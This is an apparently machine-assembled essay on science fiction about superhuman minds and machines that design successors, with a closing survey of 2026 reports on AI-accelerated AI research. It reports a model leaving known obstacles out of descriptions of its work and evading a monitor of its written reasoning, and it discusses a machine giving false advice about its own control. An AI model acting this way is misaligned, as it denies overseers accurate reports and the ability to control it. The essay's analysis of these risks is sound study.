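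The fear that superior beings will replace us differs from the fear that we will destroy them, though the same characters can provoke both. To replace humanity, the newcomers must be strong enough to push people aside and must either want to or not mind doing so. For people to destroy the newcomers, the majority need only be frightened and better armed, and the newcomers may be harmless, as Victor was. The British novelist John Wyndham wrote one book of each kind within two years. In *The Chrysalids* (1955), telepathic children with no special intelligence grow up among adults who can't tolerate any difference. In *The Midwich Cuckoos* (1957), a police officer tries to beat one of the children, who strikes him down by disordering his glands from a distance.

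In *Odd John*, each side's fear gives the other more reason to be afraid. John kills because he expects human beings to destroy his kind, and anyone who learned of the killings would have good reason to try. This can happen without any initial hatred if each side expects the other to strike first. Shiras avoids this spiral by making the first adult who learns the child's secret trustworthy, which is easier when the child has not yet hurt anybody.

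### Eugenics and the flattered reader

Eugenics, the movement that grew out of Galton's ideas, aimed to improve humanity by controlling who had children. Critics can find throughout these stories its assumptions that ability is inborn, that people come in higher and lower kinds, and that the higher kind counts for more. Beresford's narrator includes a footnote on whether genius is inherited through the mother. Stapledon's superhumans include an African boy defined by his physical energy and an Asian girl who shows no emotion, portrayals that Stoddard identifies as stereotypes common at the time.

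The charge of elitism is about whose side the author takes. In a passage Glenn quotes, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that most early writers favoured their superhumans over ordinary humans, partly because writers often credit themselves with "a proto-superhuman viewpoint". The slogan "Fans are slans" flatters readers in the same way.

The texts do offer some defence. Victor is the product of a ridiculous breeding plan, in which Stott takes the first woman who offers and hopes for a son who will be a bowler, but the boy reads Spinoza instead. Sir Deane Elmer, one of the committee members who examine Victor, is a leading figure in modern eugenics, yet when he first hears about this astonishing child he puts the matter out of his mind and writes an article on primary education. Stapledon's novel does not support belief in racial purity. His narrator calls both of John's parents mongrels,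 the father with probably Spanish and Moroccan ancestors and the mother descended from Swedes, Finns and Lapps, and the new species has members from several continents.

This answers the charge of racial purity and, in Beresford's case, of faith in planned breeding. It doesn't address the ranking of lives by intelligence, which leads to the islanders' deaths in *Odd John*. Stoddard credits Stapledon with making this consequence explicit. He has a point, since an author who wanted only to flatter his readers could have put the colonists on an empty island.

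*Slan* is harder to judge. Its story of a state that hunts people for an inherited bodily feature can be read as an attack on racial persecution, and the comparison was obvious in 1940. But van Vogt makes the persecuted minority superior to its persecutors, and much of the book's appeal comes from that superiority. Real minorities are usually no cleverer than their persecutors, and they shouldn't have to be. "In Hiding" is less open to this objection, because the boy most needs safety and somebody to talk to, and a child of average intelligence would have just as good a claim to both.

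## How writers portray a mind beyond their own

Victor Stott spends six hours explaining his theory of life, but Beresford couldn't write the explanation. Every author who writes about superhuman intelligence has this difficulty.

With enough time and a good library, a writer can create a character considerably cleverer than himself. The character can solve in one second a puzzle that took the writer a month, and recite from memory what the writer had to look up. The writer also controls the plot, so if the character predicts a stock market crash, the writer can make it happen. Detective novelists have always worked backwards in this way, choosing the murderer first and planting the clues afterwards.

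An author can't produce reasoning that would be beyond him however long he worked on it. If he can write an argument down, he has thought of it, so it doesn't show a mind out of his reach. Readers might be able to follow a superhuman argument, just as plenty of people can follow a mathematical proof they would never have found. But somebody has to find the argument first, and in a novel that has to be the author.

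### Campbell's letter

The best-known statement of the problem comes from a rejection letter that John W. Campbell, who edited *Astounding* (later renamed *Analog*) for more than thirty years, sent to Vernor Vinge. Vinge was a mathematician and novelist whose essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) later made him famous for the idea that greater-than-human minds will put the future beyond human prediction. He gives his own account of the rejection in the notes to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which appear on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*.

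In 1962, in his last year of high school, Vinge wanted to write about the first man to have a direct link between his mind and a computer. He worked out a future in which cheap fusion power had caused an economic depression, and he assumed that scientists would try the link on a chimpanzee before his hero. When he described the plot to his younger sister, she said it sounded pretty dull, except for the part about the chimpanzee. Vinge decided she had a point. He wrote the chimpanzee's story and planned to write the "important" one, about the man, once the first had made him famous. Campbell bought the chimpanzee story, and it appeared in *Analog* in 1966, as Vinge told Blaschke in a 2003 interview.

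Vernor Vinge never wrote the story he called "important", about the first human with amplified intelligence. He once tried something similar, and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

By Vinge's account, his sister, rather than Campbell's refusal, led him to write about the chimpanzee. The manuscript Campbell refused was a separate attempt. Vinge doesn't date it, but Ted Chiang puts the refusal in the 1960s in his Literary Hub essay. *Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012) identifies the manuscript as the original story about the man, which goes slightly further than Vinge's own account.

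An editor might say the first sentence of that reply to any beginner. The second makes it a claim about the subject. The moral Vinge took from it was to keep supermen offstage, or else to write about them while they are still children, as Shiras did in *Children of the Atom*, or in disguise, as Campbell did in a story called "The Idealists". Vinge adds an option that Campbell never mentioned to him, which is to wait until the superman is senile. (He credits this one to an episode of the television series *Quark*.)

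"Bookworm, Run!" shows how much a writer can do without crossing Campbell's line. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whose brain works together with a computer hidden in tunnels under Michigan. Through a connection that nobody remembered to cut, he absorbs everything in the United States government's files, about 10<sup>15</sup> bits, including the Library of Congress and many military secrets. But he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old and would rather read science fiction than do his schoolwork. When he looks at a truck, its maintenance manual floods his mind. He steals a light aircraft and crashes it because he knows the flying instructions but has no experience of flying. The Alexandrian, a review site, observes that limits like these let Vinge avoid the incomprehensible part.

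Norman does make one remarkable deduction when he realises that a Soviet spy network that the American authorities have missed is operating nearby. Vinge writes that he knows this "without any specific reason", and compares him to story heroes whose hunches seem to come from thin air. Even with a chimpanzee, Vinge gives the conclusion and leaves out most of the reasoning. Near the end, the general in charge learns that the Soviets have wired up a dog and plan to do the same to one of their leaders. The story ends as he realises that his own side will have to try the link on a human first.

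### Killing the character, or hiding him

The simplest way for a writer to avoid portraying a superhuman mind is to kill the character. Chiang points out that Beresford does this by having Victor die before he can do much, and that Pollard, De Soto and Odd John die too. He also notes that some older superhumans in *Odd John* have had little effect on the world because they prefer to stay hidden, which he calls a viable but less interesting approach. Killing the character wastes the best part of the premise, since the reader never finds out what such a mind would have done if it had been free to act.

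A writer can also keep the mind alive but out of sight, as Norvell W. Page does in "But Without Horns", a novella set in contemporary America. Fantasy Literature's *The Wonder by J.D. Beresford* summarizes it as the story of three FBI agents who go up against a mental mutant named John Miller. Page keeps Miller offstage and follows the agents instead. *Unknown* (1940), a fantasy magazine that Campbell also edited, announced the novella in its May 1940 issue, a month before publishing it, as "one of the inevitables", the story of "the man-after-man, the superman".

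The method suits a thriller, because readers will imagine an unseen enemy as cleverer than anyone the author could show them. But Miller still has to act, and the agents have to run into the consequences, so Page has to think of every trap that Miller sets. Keeping Miller out of sight also hides his motives, and readers usually assume the worst when they don't know what a powerful stranger wants.

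In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), almost the whole human race has disappeared. The characters have spent centuries in stasis, a state in which no time passes for them, and come out after the year 2250 to find the cities empty. According to *Vinge's Road to the Singularity*, Vinge seems to favour the explanation that humanity became ultra-intelligent and left for somewhere that suited its new interests. He gives only glimpses of the period just before the disappearance. One group, slightly beyond the human level, works out how to distil antimatter from the sun. Two years later, a slightly cleverer group finds that sort of project boring. Their boredom lets Vinge show that they are more intelligent without saying what interests them instead.

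Vinge told Blaschke that in hard science fiction, which tries to respect known science, readers can often see what an author has added to keep the background intelligible. Sometimes the superhuman minds haven't arrived yet, and sometimes they are "forcibly held offstage". Vinge himself had used a large disaster that knocks technology back to a level he could describe. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), he divided the galaxy into Zones that set different limits on thought. According to The Alexandrian's review, even human intelligence fails near the galactic core, Earth lies in a Slow Zone where minds can't go far past the human level, and minds can grow without limit only in the outermost region, the Transcend. Vinge in effect turned Campbell's rule into a law of physics. The law is there for the author's convenience, but the reviewer credits him for admitting this and for building stories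 around the borders between Zones.

### Starting from below

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes another approach, in which the writer starts with an animal or a person of low intelligence so that the mind that develops isn't hopelessly far beyond the reader's. In an early example, Bertram Atkey's "Slave of the Pit" (1921), a blow to the head turns a dull labourer into a near-genius, which almost destroys his marriage, and a second blow turns him back. Stapledon used a dog in *Sirius* (1944). The encyclopedia calls this novel in some ways more successful than *Odd John*, perhaps because it is hard to find a language for experience that neither writer nor reader can fully grasp.

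The most famous example is Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), which he expanded into a novel in 1966. Charlie Gordon has an IQ of 68. Surgeons try to triple it with an operation that has already worked on a mouse, Algernon, and they ask Charlie to keep a diary. He heads the first entry "progris riport", spells by ear, and writes down what the doctors tell him without understanding why they say it. Some weeks after the operation he discovers the comma, and for one entry he puts commas almost everywhere. He hasn't yet learned when to use them, so the reader can watch him learning. At his peak he writes in the long, exact sentences of a scientific report. He reports that the gain won't last, and that the greater the increase in intelligence, the faster it fades. As his own intelligence declines, the misspellings come back.

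Keyes conveys genius through the size of the change in Charlie, so he never has to write better than a capable scientist. Charlie starts out understanding less than the reader, then catches up and moves ahead. The encyclopedia calls this glimpse of genius "surprisingly convincing". But Charlie's entries can't rise much above Keyes's own level. The surgeons were aiming for an IQ of 204, yet nothing in Charlie's best entries is beyond a gifted researcher. Keyes says that Charlie has made a discovery his doctors missed, but gives only its conclusion, without the mathematics.

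Thomas M. Disch pushed the method further in *Camp Concentration* (1968), about an experiment that raises the intelligence of deserters and conscientious objectors. The prose becomes richer and harder to read as the narrator becomes more intelligent. This is bold, but difficult writing is poor evidence of intelligence, because a reader who gets lost can't easily tell whether the thought was too deep or the sentence too crowded.

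### Witnesses and results

Beresford gave Victor a narrator who understands very little of what he hears. Victor's few long speeches show why such a narrator is needed. Fantasy Literature quotes him on "pure deduction from a single premiss", which he calls an act of creation beyond the scope of human reasoning. Deduction normally draws out what the premises already contain, so calling it creation needs an explanation, and Victor doesn't give one. If he went on like this for a few more pages, a reader might start to suspect him of bluffing.

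Arthur Conan Doyle used Dr Watson in much the same way, to narrate the exploits of a cleverer man. But Sherlock Holmes explains his reasoning at the end, so the reader can check whether it works. An author can't write a superhuman's explanation, so the reader has to rely on the narrator's amazement, which is weak evidence when the narrator is infatuated, like Fido in *Odd John*.

Other writers showed only the results of superhuman thinking. A. E. van Vogt was fond of very intelligent heroes, but The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says readers must take their intelligence on trust. It finds the leaps of logic in his *The World of Null-A* (1945) often incomprehensible and "on the face of it rather silly". In Mark Clifton's "Star, Bright" (1952), the children's intelligence quickly turns into what are effectively magical powers. When readers can't see how a character got from the question to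 the answer, the character's intelligence usually looks like luck or magic.

The encyclopedia describes Shiras's children and George O. Smith's *The Fourth "R"* (1959), about a five-year-old whose mind a machine has trained, more favorably, as surprisingly plausible portrayals of superintelligence in action. One reason may be that a five-year-old who thinks like a very clever adult is astonishing for his age, but still within a novelist's ability to write. This approach works only until the child grows up.

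Metaphor can suggest the size of a superhuman mind when nothing else will. In Vinge's "True Names" (1981), a computer expert known as Mr. Slippery expands his mind through a network of machines. Leggiere (1998), in *True Names...And Other Dangers*, quotes Vinge's description of Mr. Slippery's old human self as "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". The image conveys the new mind's enormous size but none of its thoughts.

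### Letting the mind explain itself

In *The Black Cloud* (1957), by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, an intelligent cloud of interstellar gas arrives in the solar system and, after a disastrous start, converses with a group of scientists in English. Some of them try to take in everything it knows about the universe, and the attempt kills them. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction explains that human intellects are too fully programmed and too inflexible to cope with the new data. Hoyle thus makes his own inability to write the Cloud's knowledge part of the plot, and attributes the failure to the listeners. If rigid habits of thought kill them, a less educated volunteer might have done better. The reader can follow the Cloud's conversation but has to take its greater knowledge on trust.

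*Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, consists mostly of lectures by a computer. The American military built Golem to plan strategy, but it has lost interest in the work and prefers to address scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tells them that it has to simplify, and that it puts on the personality they hear for their benefit. It also argues that living creatures are only carriers for the genetic code, and that evolution does not favor them for their own sake. Golem eventually stops speaking, and its human commentators argue about why.

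The lectures are good, but they contain only what Lem himself could think of. Golem's warning that its real thoughts lie elsewhere is easy to write, since any author could add it to any lecture. Golem's silence makes the book more than a set of essays, because a reader who has found the lectures hard to follow can believe that Golem had nothing more it could usefully tell us.

Long before he wrote his essay on Beresford, Chiang let a superhuman character narrate his own story in "Understand" (1991). Leon Greco receives an experimental drug for brain damage after nearly drowning, and keeps taking it as his intelligence grows. He tells the story in the present tense, without a Watson figure to narrate for him, as he invents a new language to think in and learns to control his own body and mind. He then meets another patient whose intelligence has grown in the same way. The Encyclopedia of Science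 Fiction describes their conflict as rising to "dizzying levels of abstract cognition".

Chiang conveys what he can of a superhuman mind by describing the form of Leon's thoughts. We learn that Leon sees patterns everywhere and that his language is better than ours, but we never read a sentence of it. Leon also dies, so the story keeps to the convention that Chiang later identified in other people's work. But here the opponent who destroys him is another superhuman, who survives and has plans to save the world, though the story ends before they begin.

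### The beginner and the grandmaster

The superior mind often loses in these stories. It dies young, regresses or destroys itself, and ordinary life resumes. Writers chose these endings because they needed a way to finish the story, not because they had estimated the odds, but readers can easily take such endings as evidence about what happens to superhuman minds. The hidden minds create the opposite impression, because nobody sees them make a mistake.

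*The Death of Higher Beings in Science Fiction* explains the missing supermen differently, arguing that the genre's typical hero justifies himself by his competence, so writers avoided beings who would make it worthless. It quotes a Robert Heinlein character who would kill a villain but says a superman would make him feel too inferior to go on living. Wounded pride can't be the whole explanation, since Stapledon and Shiras plainly liked their superhumans and had the same trouble writing them. But it may help explain why writers who needed to remove their superhumans from the story so often had them defeated, when sending them away, as Vinge did, solves the problem just as well.

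Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes predicting a stronger player's moves from predicting how the game will end. A beginner playing the world chess champion can't predict the champion's moves, because if he could, he would be as good as the champion. Yet he can be almost certain that he'll lose. Someone who chose legal moves at random would be just as hard to predict from move to move, but the beginner would expect to win. So a person can know the likely outcome of a superior mind's actions without being able to follow its thinking.

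Campbell's letter is about the specific actions a superhuman mind would take. A writer could still get the outcome right by having the humans lose without ever working out how. But that would be hard to make into a satisfying plot, and pulp editors wanted happy endings.

In "Bookworm, Run!", Vinge lets the humans catch Norman but still portrays him as smarter than they are. They catch him because he runs too far from his computer and his mind breaks down. General Pederson, who has caught him, still concludes that "we can't outthink that which, by definition, is smarter than we". He points out that in under six hours an experimental animal escaped from the most secure post in America, eluded a large armed force and uncovered a spy ring. He calls the capture "more an accident than anything else" and says that with time to think, Norman would probably have worked out the distance limit for himself.

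The chess comparison is limited because both players want checkmate, whereas nobody in Beresford's novel could have said what Victor would count as winning. Chess players also start with equal armies. A champion who gives up his queen and both rooks may well lose to a decent amateur. Odd John's small colony was in roughly that position, so his defeat is believable. Victor's defeat is harder to accept as a fair test, because he did less to protect himself than a much duller child might have.

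## Machines that design better machines

A mind cleverer than any human might be able to build one cleverer still. None of the characters discussed so far does this. Charlie Gordon comes closest when he uses his increased intelligence to study the operation that gave it to him, but he learns only that the operation fails. If he had found an improvement, he might have used the extra intelligence to find another, and it is hard to say where that would have ended. Butler noticed in 1863 that machinery already helped to make machinery, but in his letter people still design it. In John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932), machines take over the designing.

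### Campbell's three generations

Campbell was twenty-two when *Amazing Stories* published the story, according to Boing Boing's *In 1932, John W. Campbell imagined machines outliving humanity*. About thirty years later, he told Vinge that nobody could write about a superhuman mind.

The story takes place in 2538. Thinking machines do all the productive work, and the human population has fallen from nearly ten billion to two million. Most people spend their time on games and mock battles, but a few still do science alongside the machines. The machines reason one step at a time and always reach the right answer eventually, while people sometimes jump straight to it without knowing how.

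Then aliens called the Outsiders arrive. Their green beams kill all life, even microbes, but don't harm machines. The machines destroy the first hundred ships, then start designing better machines when they learn that about ten thousand more ships are coming, powered by an energy source that nobody on Earth understands.

Nearly all the machines work together to build F-1, a single brain that holds all of science, and they finish it in a day. F-1 can't find the new energy source by logic. It asks a human scientist named Roal what he is thinking about, and Roal wonders why the electron in a hydrogen atom never falls all the way into the proton. F-1 finds that it can't derive Roal's idea by logic but can start from the idea and work backwards. It builds F-2, which runs on the new energy, and burns out its own generators in the process. F-2 says that repairs are possible but "not worth it, my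 type is better", and dissolves F-1 into a stream of atoms.

F-2 makes a ruling machine to direct the defence, but the defence fails and the Outsiders sweep the planet from pole to pole. Only Roal and his colleague Trest survive, protected by a screen that F-2 devised too late to save anyone else. Roal imagines a machine made of pure force instead of metal, and F-2 goes outside to build it.

F-2 needs two attempts to do this, and a power plant nearly five hundred feet high. The first attempt produces a small white sphere, which tells F-2 that things made of matter are inefficient and that "I can exist quite alone", then fires at F-2. F-2 has already moved, and the power plant destroys the sphere. The second attempt produces a golden sphere that is friendly and immensely powerful. It turns the Outsiders' flagship inside out without damaging it and sends the whole fleet home.

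Three new generations follow the thinking machines that people had made: F-1, F-2 and the beings of force. The series seems to end there. F-2, who turns out to be the narrator, is writing some 125,000 years later, when there are countless millions of these beings, and mentions no successor to them. The golden sphere says it is growing, and it doubles in width while the others watch, but Campbell's title, "The Last Evolution", suggests that he meant the beings of force to be the final stage.

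The machines can alter their own bodies, and one uses its own parts to build a defensive screen while Roal is still talking. But none of them redesigns its own mind. Each better mind is a new machine, and F-2 takes apart the machine that designed it. Roal supplies the decisive ideas, first the hint for F-2 and then the one for the sphere, as F-2 acknowledges. If he had died in the first attack, the machines might have found the answers eventually, since Campbell insists that they always do, but hardly in time.

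### Why nobody in the story is horrified

Humanity dies out, yet the story's tone is almost cheerful, partly because the machines are innocent. They fight for people as long as there are people to fight for, and F-2 promises Roal and Trest to carry on "in your name". The narrator's own kind is also dying out. F-2 calls both people and metal machines "poor and inefficient", and it accepts for machines the same fate it asks people to accept.

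Campbell also has one of the victims, Roal, judge the outcome. Roal calls the machines the children of men and says humanity was always a parasite, living first on plants and later on food that machines made. He concludes that man is gone "and it is better".

This works only because Campbell has arranged for somebody else to do the killing. Roal says that nature has removed a parasite that would have held the machines back, which sounds very much like a motive. Without the Outsiders, Campbell would have had to decide what superior machines do about two million idle dependants. (He returned to that dependence in "The Machine" three years later.)

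The white sphere is harder to fit into the cheerful reading. It complains that matter is inefficient, much as F-2 complained about F-1, and F-2 acted on its complaint too. F-1 no longer worked when F-2 dissolved it, but the same principle applied, that the better type needn't bother with the worse one. The golden sphere says that F-2 came close to "destroying all things" on the first try. Campbell never explains what F-2 did differently the second time. F-2 survived the mistake because it controlled a power plant stronger than the thing it was making, but that wouldn't have protected it against the golden sphere.

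### Good's argument, premise by premise

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, put the idea in general form. The paper is Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which most writers date to 1965. It grew out of talks that he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, and he finished the slightly amended version in May 1964, according to the note that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. The argument itself takes up only a few sentences:

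1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

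The conclusion that the machine could design a better one is stronger than it looks. If people have built the best machine they can, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, which is the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to whatever it builds next.

Good's definition has a gap. He compares the machine with any one person, but designing a computer takes thousands of people, with factories and decades of accumulated techniques. A machine could out-think every individual on Earth and still not match all of them together. Good would probably have replied that people could make copies of the machine, or that "far surpass" covers the difference. That may be right, but it means the first machine has to be extremely capable, and the argument doesn't establish whether anyone will build it. Good thought that somebody probably would within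 the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that tracks failed predictions, has marked that forecast as wrong, but the missed date doesn't affect his reasoning because it isn't one of the premises.

The weakest point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a better machine starts a series of improvements, but they might get smaller or take longer and longer to find. An intelligence explosion requires them to stay large and come quickly, and Good doesn't argue for either.

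People often leave out the condition at the end of Good's statement. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, for example, ends the passage just before the word "provided". Good's full claim is that people could stop inventing if the machine were docile, which leaves open what happens if it isn't. He requires the machine to be willing to tell people how to control it, rather than requiring that they already know, so it must be cooperative before anyone has learned how to keep it that way. Campbell's white sphere would have failed this test at once, but a machine that gave false advice about its own control would be harder to catch.

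None of this put Good off. He opened the paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early.

### What the argument adds to the story

Campbell's machines improve because aliens attack, because Roal happens to be thinking about hydrogen, and because there is a new kind of energy to find. A reader who doubts any of this can dismiss the story. Good's argument is much harder to dismiss because it involves no aliens and doesn't depend on how the machine works. Anyone who rejects it has to say which premise is false. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction, and added that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously".

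Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and he declined to describe the principles of those later machines, writing only "who am I to guess". Campbell later told Vinge that this part was impossible to write.

In Good's argument, designing a better machine apparently takes only thought. F-2, however, needs an enormous power plant before it can build anything better than itself, and it finds out that one of its designs has gone badly wrong only by switching the machine on.

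### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers, only to illustrate how much depends on the time each redesign takes. Suppose a machine needs 8 years to produce a better version of itself. In one case, each later redesign takes half as long as the one before because the designer keeps getting cleverer. In the other, each takes one and a half times as long because the easy improvements are made first.

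| Redesign | Half as long each time: years taken | Total so far | One and a half times as long: years taken | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 38 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 27 | 65 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 15.5 | 40.5 | 105.5 |

If the first redesign takes 8 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never passes 16 years, however many redesigns there are. This limit equals the first time divided by one minus the ratio between successive times, so 8 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 16. The formula holds only when the ratio is below one. At a ratio of 1.5, the total has no limit, and the sixth redesign alone takes more than sixty years.

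No real machine could follow the first pattern to the end. The twentieth redesign would have to take about eight minutes, which is too little time to make new chips.

A short total time also doesn't determine how able the machine becomes. Suppose the first redesign doubles its ability, the next increases it by half, the next by a quarter, and so on. All the redesigns still finish within 16 years, but the final machine is not quite five times as able as the original. That would matter a great deal, but an explosion requires the gains to stay reasonably large while the times shrink.

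Machine self-improvement can also be gradual and unending. In Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956), the later computers design their own successors, but each takes a million years or more to do so.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that when AI systems help with AI research, the feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Growth depends on which tasks the systems get better at, whether those tasks were holding research back, and whether hardware, energy or experiments run short. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder. In that model, a system can start to amplify itself before anyone sees progress speed up, and progress can also be very fast without self-amplification.

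### The evidence in 2026

Good's premise about design stopped being purely hypothetical in 2026, because AI companies were using their own models to help build the next ones. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May. In September, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028. Both claims are the companies' own and appear in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese guide to how AI "teaches itself".

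The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. At Google the share is above 75%, yet only 11.9% of proposed code changes involved very little human interaction, according to 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026). In the RAND Corporation paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) find that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so people still fill Roal's role.

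In some small experiments, one program also improves another. The start-up Weco had one AI agent rewrite another agent's code for eight days, and 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the result beat a version human engineers had tuned for two years. But some of the speed-ups found along the way were false, and Weco claims only the lowest level of self-improvement. Checking is also expensive, and 虎嗅网 cites work in which it took 75% to 94% of the cost. Wen (2026) reviewed the whole field in September and concluded in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing them, but that nobody has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

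The best evidence on speed concerns Anthropic. Its safety policy sets a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August the company judged its models to be still short of this threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, the current name for the process.) A month later, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5.

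Anthropic also let METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

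METR acknowledges most of the finding's weaknesses. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the true speed-up on well-defined tasks could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Employees guessed in office polls that the latest model made them up to twelve times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The worst problem is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, and accepted that outsiders would find it harder to check METR's work. His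 reason may be good, but readers still have to trust the 80% figure without seeing most of that evidence.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic reversed its earlier "no" and told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. In the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

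Good's explosion requires the improvements themselves to keep raising the pace of redesign, so even a real doubling is not enough if it happens only once. In the illustration, a machine that doubled its pace once and then held it would take 8 years over the first redesign and 4 over each later one, finishing three redesigns in 16 years instead of two.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 15 September 2026) examines whether AI progress can speed itself up. Each link in the loop has an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by one per cent. The paper multiplies the elasticities around each loop, so one weak link can hold back the rest. Its rough calculation is that the loops are not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. It also allows for AI that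 gets better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at much else. METR's figures, published seven weeks later, don't overturn the calculation, because they measure the speed of progress and not whether it can feed itself. METR did say that it saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident of this.

Good's docility condition has also come up in practice. In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model it had released to the public with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. According to the company's own report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model behaved much like its predecessor on most tests of whether it does what its makers intend, but it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it described its work. In some tests it was also better at evading a monitor that reads its written reasoning.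 Good was counting on a machine that would tell us things, so these results bear on his condition even though they are far less dramatic than a white sphere opening fire.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. He said the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that safety research is exempt, and that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety.

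## Rebellious machines and the rules meant to restrain them

Good's last invention had to be docile, but he didn't discuss why it might not be. Writers had by then been imagining reasons for more than forty years. People tend to remember robot uprisings as one story, but the machines have quite different motives. Some resent being slaves, and some hate their makers. HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, has orders that he can't reconcile, while Colossus, in the novel of that name, is doing its job. The motive affects how an uprising could be prevented. Freeing a slave might end his resentment, but a machine that is only carrying out its instructions has no grievance to appease.

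### Slaves who want to be masters

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour, and entered science fiction through Karel Capek's 1920 play, whose English version is titled *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Capek, 1923). In the play, a factory makes workers out of an artificial living substance. Their designer left out everything that didn't help them work, such as the ability to feel happy or play the piano. A robot costs a hundred and fifty dollars and three-quarters of a cent an hour to run, so any manufacturer who doesn't buy them will go bankrupt.

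The managers have several ways of controlling the robots. If a robot has a fit of defiance, they send it to the stamping mill. Only the company has the formula for making more robots, so the managers expect any rebels to come begging for it. When news of a revolt arrives, Harry Domin, the general manager, also plans to open a factory in every country and make robots of different colours and languages, so that they will hate one another too much to unite.

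Helena Glory came to the island to liberate the robots but married Domin instead. She persuades Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, to make some of them more human, hoping that they will hate people less. One of these is Radius, who works in the library. Helena tells him that his brain is better than a human's. He smashes some statues and tells her that people do nothing but give orders. When she offers to put him in charge of other robots, he replies that he wants to be "master over people". She saves him from the stamping mill, and he later leads the attack on the house.

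Resentment of slavery explains only part of this. A slave who wants no master might be content with freedom, but Radius also wants slaves. The robots' manifesto calls man a parasite, orders them to kill every human being, and then tells them to get back to work. When the last man alive later asks why they did it, Radius says that slaughter and domination are necessary for anyone who wants to be human, and adds, "Read history." Helena got the more human robots she had asked for. (She was half right about the benefits, because two of the altered robots fall in love at the end.)

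The characters disagree about the cause. Gall blames his alterations. Busman, the business manager, works out that there is only one altered robot for every million ordinary ones, and blames the number of robots, which the company made because customers kept ordering them. They could both be right, since Gall's changes explain why some robots wanted a revolt and the number of robots explains why it succeeded. Neither explanation includes the weapons. People had given robots guns to use against workers who were smashing the machines, and governments had then used robots as soldiers in wars with each other.

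The robots have strength, numbers and excellent memories, but not superhuman intelligence, although they claim in their manifesto to be more intelligent than people. Helena has burnt the formula, and they can't work it out again. They have killed everyone who might have helped, and spared only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands. They have also dug up a billion tons of coal that nobody needs. One of them tells Alquist that robots can do anything that human beings show them, which is a fair description of their limits.

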